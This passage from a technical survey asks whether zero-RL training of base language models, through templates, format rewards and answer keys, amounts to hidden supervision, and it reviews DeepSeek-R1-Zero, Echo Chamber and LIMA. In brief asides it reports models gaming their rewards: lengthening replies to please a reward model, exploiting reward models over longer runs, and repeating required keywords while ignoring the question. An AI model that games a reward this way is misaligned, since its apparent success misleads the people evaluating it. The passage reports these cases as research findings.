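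Under the hash request, the box-trained model lost 10 points with strict scoring and none with lenient scoring. This is format gain in reverse, because the model still solved the problems but put the answers in the wrong place. Results on GSM8K were similar. Matching the request to the training format raised the strict score by 42.7 points, averaged over both requests, and did not change the lenient score.

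The hash-trained model used the hash signs in 99.4% of its MATH-500 outputs, up from 63.4%, yet its score did not rise. GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, and the model had apparently learned to write only digits after the hash signs. For 180 of the MATH-500 problems, the answer is something else, such as a fraction or a negative number. The model wrote only digits for 159 of them and got 13 right, compared with 87 before training. In one output it correctly worked out and boxed −50, then wrote 50 after the hash signs.

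Supervised fine-tuning can create the same kind of habit. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 7,377 solutions and found that changing only the marker before the final answer reversed the model's preference between the two formats. All these experiments started with instruction-tuned models. A base model has less instruction-following ability to lose, but training it with one template does not train it on other requests.

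### Varied requests without example responses

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train base models on tens of thousands of different requests rather than a single one. They took prompts from an instruction-tuning dataset without the responses, attached one or more checkable instructions to each, and rewarded the model for each instruction it met. They gave the base models a chat template with an instruction to reason before answering.

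The training included the types of instruction that IFEval tests, so a high IFEval score is partly a result of that training. IFBench, which the same team built, uses 58 types that the training did not include.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before this training | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, after | 87.8 | 53.7 |
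| Llama-3.1-8B base, after | 88.2 | 54.1 |

The Qwen base model, trained without example responses, overtook the untrained instruction-tuned version on both tests. It also beat the trained instruction-tuned version on unfamiliar instructions, a result Pyatkin and colleagues attribute to the reasoning template. So a template and a reward can teach job 5 if the requests vary enough, at least for instructions that a program can check.

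The same Qwen base model was poor at nearly everything else. It won 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and solved 15.3% of GSM8K. The reward measured only whether the model followed the attached instructions, not how well it did the task. For example, when asked for the most profitable price for a flower shop's pots and required to include certain keywords, the model repeated the keywords in bold and never addressed the question.

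Adding a learned reward for general quality reduced this problem in a model that had already been instruction-tuned. With the extra reward, the model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval instead of 21.3, but 86.1 on IFEval instead of 92.2. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report the same test on a base model.

Training data that varies in one respect may still be uniform in another. After training on single requests, the Qwen base model scored 57.4 on IFEval's instructions when they were given later in a conversation, as requests to rewrite an earlier reply. The instruction-tuned model scored 85.2 after the same training.

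Experiments in *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also support the value of variety in training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to GSM8K lowered a model's score for staying in character from 3.19 to 3.06. With a randomly chosen persona in each training prompt, the score rose to 3.41 and accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered the score to 2.53, so narrow supervised training did more harm here than narrow reinforcement learning.

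In the last stage of training their trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues used three system prompts, each with its own length limit. The finished model's responses averaged about 2,400, 8,100 or 20,800 tokens, depending on the prompt. The model had learned to follow a length instruction because its training included more than one such instruction.

In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 trained its base model on mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, first separately and then together. Training on the mixture improved the model in every area, but less than training on that area alone did.

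### What DeepSeek added for R1

DeepSeek found similar limits in R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's reasoning as hard to read and sometimes a mixture of English and Chinese. The model was also limited in writing and in answering open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributes to training on reasoning tasks alone. R1-Zero scored 46.6 on IFEval, well above the *SimpleRL-Zoo* models, but it is also much larger. Without a score for its base model, we can't tell how much the training contributed.

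DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as R1-Zero, alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table compares R1-Zero with R1 after each stage.

| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 24.7 | 77.9 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on cold-start examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 74.0 |
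| After fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with reward models | 83.3 | 87.6 | 79.8 |

The *cold-start* examples were a few thousand easy-to-follow responses in a conversational style. After fine-tuning on these alone, the model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval, about two-thirds of R1's final lead. It scored 19 points lower on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss.

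The reinforcement learning on reasoning raised R1's IFEval score by only 0.3 points, while similar training in *SimpleRL-Zoo* raised every base model's score by more. This may be because the base models gained mainly by learning to answer and stop, which R1 had already learned from the cold-start examples.

DeepSeek fixed some problems without example responses. To reduce language mixing, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Scores on AlpacaEval rose most in the last stage, when DeepSeek added *reward models*, networks trained to score replies for helpfulness and safety. The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model being trained began to exploit them in longer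 runs.

DeepSeek gives the same reason for not relying on reinforcement learning alone: nobody can check a piece of writing as reliably as a program can check a sum. For tasks like writing, it had people create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning only briefly.

Tang and colleagues also found their model's output hard to read, and they addressed this without human examples. They collected the model's shortest correct solutions, had the model cut redundant passages, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited solutions. They tested the final model only on mathematics, so their results give little evidence about how it handles writing or general questions.

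### A learned reward for open-ended tasks

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* reports an attempt to cover open-ended tasks without a fine-tuning stage. A team at Tencent trained Qwen3 base models with a tag template and a format reward. About 304,000 of the prompts were mathematics and science problems with known answers. Another 36,000 came from real conversations with chatbots, and a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B scored each reply to these.

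The table compares the results with Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which answered without a thinking stage, and with UniReason, a model trained on mathematics alone. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval cover general requests, and WritingBench covers writing.

| Model | Arena-Hard | WritingBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.6 | 7.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general zero-RL | 86.2 | 7.7 | 61.9 |
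| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 86.3 | 7.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, general zero-RL | 89.3 | 8.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, UniReason | 76.9 | 1.2 | 41.1 |

The zero-RL models scored higher on all three tests. A controlled comparison on the 8B model confirms that the conversation prompts and their reward caused this advantage. After 450 steps, the model scored 71.5 on Arena-Hard when trained on reasoning problems alone and 84.8 with conversation prompts mixed in. The two versions were about equal on mathematics and science.

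The learned reward was harder to use than a program that checks answers. At first the replies kept getting longer while the thinking sections stayed the same length, because the reward model gave long replies higher scores. The team had to add a penalty for replies that were much longer than the thinking before them. Training on conversations alone failed even with the penalty, and the team stopped it after about 150 steps.

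For open-ended writing and chat, this method fills much of the gap without example responses. Its lead over instruction tuning is less certain than it appears in the table, because the zero-RL models could think before answering and the instruction-tuned ones could not. The team did not compare its models with Qwen3's thinking mode, acknowledging that its own models' reasoning could not yet match reasoning learned from much larger models.

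The method also replaces the example responses with scores from a reward model trained to match human preferences, so people's judgments about good replies still reach the model. Those scores measure overall quality, and a reply can score well while missing the user's word limit. The published results include no test, such as IFEval, that would catch this.

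## Is the template a hidden stage of supervision?

People contribute a good deal to zero-RL even without a reward model. They write the template, decide which output format earns a reward, and collect problems with known answers. Whether this amounts to a small stage of supervision depends partly on what people supplied, which varies between experiments.

The table compares seven cases. In the last, *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own small models, so they knew exactly what the pretraining text contained.

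| Case | Example responses | Written instruction | Rule about form | Reference answers | Question–answer text in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | A thousand or more | Varied requests | None | None | Varies |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | Four sentences | Reward for think tags | Yes | Some, including answers by OpenAI's models |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, plain prompt | None | "Let's think step by step" | Only the extractor's | About 8,000 | Undisclosed |
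| Format reward alone (Xin and colleagues) | None | Reason step by step, box the answer | Reward for a valid box | None | Undisclosed |
| Varied instructions (Pyatkin and colleagues) | None | Reason first, plus varied requests | A check for each instruction | None | Undisclosed |
| Three-rule adapter (Hewitt and colleagues) | None | None | Three hand-written rules | None | Unknown for Llama 2 |
| *Echo Chamber* | None | None described | None | Yes | Millions of solved problems |

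Only instruction tuning has example responses, but no row is empty. Three positions are possible, depending on which columns one thinks matter.

### Nobody writes a response for the model

The first position is that the template isn't supervision in the relevant sense. R1-Zero had no example responses to imitate, and it generated every token that GRPO reinforced.

Who wrote the training text seems to matter more than the training formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well when it imitated its own well-formed outputs as when it was trained with GRPO on a format reward, but imitating the solutions supplied with the problems made it worse. So a defender of this position can accept that reinforcement learning sometimes amounts to imitation, because the model is imitating its own outputs.

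The results also differ from those of instruction tuning. DeepSeek applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an older mathematics model from Alibaba. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A small amount of instruction tuning supplied through the template would not easily explain this lead. But the accuracy reward and the long training run probably account for most of it, so the comparison is evidence about the whole method more than about the template.

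The case against hidden supervision has two weak spots. First, the example output in the R1 template is a demonstration with its content replaced by placeholders. Second, Guo and colleagues go too far in the supplement to their *Nature* paper when they call the model's exploration "independent of human priors". They write in the same supplement that mathematics and code in the pretraining text enabled the base model to generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones, so those candidates owe a great deal to people.

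### An instruction that training turns into a habit

On the second position, the template is a small amount of supervision. People write it to describe the behaviour they want, and the reward trains that behaviour into the weights. A sentence asking for a plan specifies an output, as a thousand example responses would, but is much shorter.

The best evidence comes from the five-instruction experiment by Taveekitworachai and colleagues, who also used a language model to classify the trained models' behaviour. In four of the five cases, the behaviour that increased most was the one named in the instruction. For example, the model told to plan wrote a numbered list of steps and carried them out. Changing one instruction and one tag was enough to produce recognisably different models, even though none of them had example plans to copy.

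Each instruction also had its own format reward, though, which enforced the use of the tags but not the rest of the instruction. Two of the runs suggest that the wording alone has limited effect. Under the coding instruction, Qwen2.5-7B often solved the problem in prose and then filled the code tags with a comment saying no code was needed. The model told to use examples that weren't in the prompt ended up referring to such examples less than any of the others, yet it had the highest average score.

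This makes the second position more precise. Following an instruction seems to become a lasting habit when it is directly rewarded or when it helps the model reach correct answers. Otherwise, the model can stop following it. R1-Zero's tags meet the first condition. Thinking before answering probably meets the second, since DeepSeek's format reward checks only that the thinking section is present.

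### The examples were already in the pretraining text

The third position is that the supervision happens during pretraining. Pretraining text contains interviews, forum threads, textbooks with worked answers and, more recently, conversations with chatbots, so a model trained on it has already seen many demonstrations of answering questions. The template then makes the model continue a document of this kind.

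DeepSeek's supplement gives this position some support. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But it accepts that the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, through their answers on those pages. OpenAI had tuned its chat models partly on responses that people wrote, so some human demonstrations may have reached R1-Zero through chatbot answers in the crawled web pages.

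Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much such text there was, and the supplement doesn't give its share. It can't have been enough to make the model answer questions reliably without a template, since DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the six models Liu and colleagues tested that way. That fits the idea that the model could already answer questions but needed a cue, though ordinary human dialogue in the pretraining data could explain it just as well.

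The supplement also reports an IFEval score for the base model, which the main paper leaves out. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 58.6 before any instruction tuning, and R1-Zero scored 46.6. If the test conditions were comparable, the base model could already follow checkable instructions more than half of the time, and reinforcement learning under a single template made it worse at following them. All ten *SimpleRL-Zoo* models improved, but their highest starting score was only 24.6, so their scores had much less room to fall.

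The "chicken" experiment by Wang, Dravid and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed the training text itself. They also found that forcing a good opening during reinforcement learning let a model reach comparable accuracy in fewer updates. This makes sense if much of the early training goes into finding the right cue. They also note that seeing a behaviour after training doesn't show that the model lacked the ability beforehand.

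### Which pretraining format survives

*Echo Chamber* tests the third position from the other end, by tracing what reinforcement learning does to formats that the researchers had put into the pretraining data themselves. They trained models of 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch on mathematical documents and up to three sets of solved problems, each with its own recognisable style:

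- TinyGSM has 12.3 million grade-school problems solved in Python, always inside a function with the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, also solved in code but between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems solved in ordinary language, with a boxed answer.

Each solution came directly after its problem, with no chat markers between them. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba used this arrangement for Qwen2.5-Math. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions with only an accuracy reward. The scoring code could parse all three styles, so it favoured none of them.

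A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets mixed the styles at first. Within one pass through the GSM8K questions, it was writing almost only TinyGSM code, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. Models trained on other mixtures also converged on a single style. No one had trained the model to imitate new solutions or told it to write Python, so the style must have come from pretraining.

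The winner isn't always the most common style. One small model started with 62% of its outputs in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and it still converged on TinyGSM. GRPO's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that the common style is right 10% of the time, the rarer one 30%, and the remaining outputs never. The mean reward is then about 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.35. In a large group, outputs in the rarer style have an average advantage of about +0.44, and those in the common style about −0.13. Training therefore makes the common style less likely overall, although some of its outputs earn full reward. (Most of the paper's runs used PPO, but the GRPO runs showed the same convergence, with less stable training.)

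Accuracy doesn't fully explain the choice either. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in that mixture, the model started with similar proportions but converged on OpenMathInstruct1, the less accurate style. Its final accuracy was lower, and its performance declined towards the end of training. Model size also mattered. A billion-parameter model trained on all three sets converged on ordinary language, which had been its rarest style and was less accurate than TinyGSM at the start. The styles came from pretraining in every case, but how often each appeared at the start wasn't enough to predict which one the model would converge on.

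Selection doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a small model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had only one style to choose from and still improved. Some of the change was tidying, such as settling on one kind of quotation mark. But the billion-parameter model trained on all three sets also rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, although its reinforcement learning had used only the easier GSM8K questions. GPT-4.5 compared its wrong answers with the later correct ones and mostly attributed the original errors to misread questions and faulty logic. A language model's explanation of another model's mistakes is only rough evidence, but it suggests that the training did more than pick a format.

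These results support the third position, with the amendment that a reward can make the selection without a template, as it did in *Echo Chamber*. R1-Zero used both, and its template narrowed the options before the model received any reward.

### Earlier doubts about how much instruction tuning teaches

The idea that training after pretraining mostly selects existing behaviour is older than R1-Zero. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 of them from web forums and wikiHow. People judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. *LIMA* proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users.

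In the same year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a tuned Llama 2 model write replies and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice was the same at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the larger differences were in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and these differences became rarer as a reply went on.

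They then tried to do without tuning. Their prompt contained a set of written rules and three example questions with carefully styled answers, and on their own test it made some base models perform as well as tuned ones. The method therefore still used demonstrations, but only in the prompt and not to update the weights. For comparison, they also tried a bare template with markers for the question and the answer, which they describe as a consistent way to get a base model to respond. Zero-RL later used similar templates.

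Hewitt and colleagues objected in 2024 that agreement on most tokens doesn't prove that tuning makes a simple change. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, and it could still be very hard to say which of the other moves to change. They answered the objection with a three-rule adapter, which showed that a few crude changes can have a surprisingly large effect. The rule that mattered most gradually raises the probability of stopping, and the R1 template has no sentence for that job. Without this rule, the win rate against the instruction-tuned model fell from 24.4% to 10.4%, compared with 14.3% without the penalty on repetition and 16.3% without the changes to fifteen tokens.

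They also replaced the words "user" and "assistant" in the template markers with the letters A and B when training a model on responses alone. The win rate hardly changed, falling from 43.3% to 41.8%. The meaning of a marker may therefore help a base model before training but matter very little afterwards.

Later replies have been less favorable to prompting. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested Lin's prompt on more models using MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The table compares prompted base models with their developers' tuned versions, some of which were also trained with reinforcement learning.

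| Model | First turn, prompted | First turn, tuned | Second turn, prompted | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two models were in Lin's original study, and they are the only ones here for which prompting kept up, though only in the first turn. The second turn was worse for every model. The prompt contained only single-turn examples, and adding a second turn to them raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Models seem to learn little from a prompt beyond what its examples cover.

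The written rules in the prompt made no clear difference, with or without the examples, but sampling settings had a large effect. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, a Mistral base model scored about 6.6 in the first turn with no prompt, compared with 7.0 with Lin's full prompt. Part of the apparent effect of good examples therefore came from the base model no longer repeating itself.

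If instruction tuning mostly selects behaviour that a model already has, a template can replace more of it. This body of work suggests that a template can best replace tuning for answering, stopping and replying in a basic style, but it is much less encouraging about longer conversations. *LIMA* also gives a reason to doubt that one template can cover varied requests. In a smaller experiment, training on 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange produced a more helpful model than training on 2,000 wikiHow titles, which nearly all ask how to do something, even though both sets had excellent answers.

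### How much information people put in

The superficial alignment hypothesis ran into trouble because nobody had defined its terms. Some critics took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible performance, found that they didn't, and rejected it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that could help here. They ask how long the shortest program is that makes a given model reach a given score:

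$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ on } T \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

Here *T* is the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all counted in bits. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every measured length is an upper bound.

The three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits was enough to bring Olmo-3-32B to 72.2%. The R1 template is about 420 characters long, or roughly 3,400 bits at eight bits per character, so an input of that size can plausibly make a large difference. The programs that reached the best scores on IFEval were a little over 10 million bits long, which again means that a short template is far too small to specify how to obey varied requests.

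Bits also give a rough measure of how much information people supply in zero-RL. If each of 8,000 reference answers is a whole number below 1,000, each answer takes about 10 bits and the whole answer key takes about 80,000. That is more than 20 times the size of the template, not counting the text of the questions. By this count, the answers are a better place to look for hidden supervision than the template.

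### What the word "supervision" covers

Much of the disagreement is about what "supervision" means. If it means giving the model responses to imitate, zero-RL has none after pretraining. If it has the older machine learning sense of learning from inputs with known correct outputs, a set of problems with an answer key is supervision, and the accuracy reward uses it. If it means any human description of the desired output, the template and the format reward count too. Including text that people wrote for other purposes would make the term too broad to distinguish one language model's training from another's, because every language model would be supervised from its first training step.

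R1-Zero is therefore accurately described as trained "without supervised fine-tuning", but "without supervision" is accurate only in the narrowest sense. Someone who accepts every entry in the first table can still hold any of the three positions. Even if everyone agreed on the terms, two disagreements would remain, and experiments could settle both.

### A base model that has never seen a dialogue

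The first is whether the method works on a base model whose pretraining text contains no dialogue and no questions with answers. The third position predicts that it would fail or at least start very slowly. Published experiments come close to testing this but don't quite do it:

- Every mixture described in *Echo Chamber* includes solved problems, and the one without general mathematical documents consists of nothing else.
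- OLMo-7B had no instruction data added on purpose, but its web pages could still have contained plenty of questions and answers.
- DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for its experiment because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. This rules out copying that model's long reasoning. It doesn't rule out ordinary dialogue or worked solutions.

A proper test would train one model on the full pretraining data and another on the same data with question-and-answer text removed, then give both the same template and rewards. The filtering would be difficult because questions and answers appear in novels, court records and school textbooks.

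R1-Zero's run produced five million outputs. If a model without any such pretraining gave a correct and readable answer once in a million attempts, only about five outputs in a run of that size would earn the accuracy reward. The first position relies on exploration, which at this scale can't find behaviour that is practically absent at the start.

### Taking the template away

The second question is whether the behaviour persists without the template. Let *t* be the template, *q* a question and *o* an output. Zero-RL trains π(*o* | *t*, *q*), the probability of the output given the template and the question. It never trains π(*o* | *q*), the probability given the question alone, which changes only as a side effect of updating the shared weights. The comparison between the template and a stage of fine-tuning would be much stronger if the behaviour persisted without the template. Otherwise,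 the template would be closer to a prompt that the model had learned to use well.

The clearest test of this kind comes from a different field. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains agents to do computer tasks using only the access they need. The researchers used a long prompt to start reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, then shortened the prompt for testing.

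| Prompt at test time | Safe success before training | Safe success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 61.65% | 97.63% |
| Without the wording on least privilege | 60.92% | 97.63% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% |

The trained agent lost only a quarter of a point when the prompt shrank to one line, so the behaviour was evidently in the weights by then. But the starting model had already scored 58% with one line, and it could respond without relying on the prompt, which a pure base model might not be able to do.

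*RULE* (2025), which trains models to refuse questions about material they should forget, reports a less successful experiment. The researchers used a system prompt to elicit refusals but left it out of the reinforcement learning updates, so they trained π(*o* | *q*) on outputs sampled from π(*o* | *t*, *q*). This had a limited effect, and they suspect that the model never learned to connect refusing with a persistent signal. Ordinary zero-RL differs because it keeps the template throughout training, but the result suggests that removing the template too early can prevent the model from learning the behavior.

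For mathematics, the closest evidence is the prompt swap by Li, Liu and colleagues, in which about half of the newly answered questions were still answered after the swap, so the behaviour had become only partly independent of the training prompt. Asking the bare question, with no template, would be a harder test, and it would be easy to run on the zero-RL models that are already public. The Qwen2.5 models would be a poor choice because they answer bare questions before any RL training. Llama or DeepSeek base models answer less often without a template, so they would show much more clearly whether training had made the template unnecessary.
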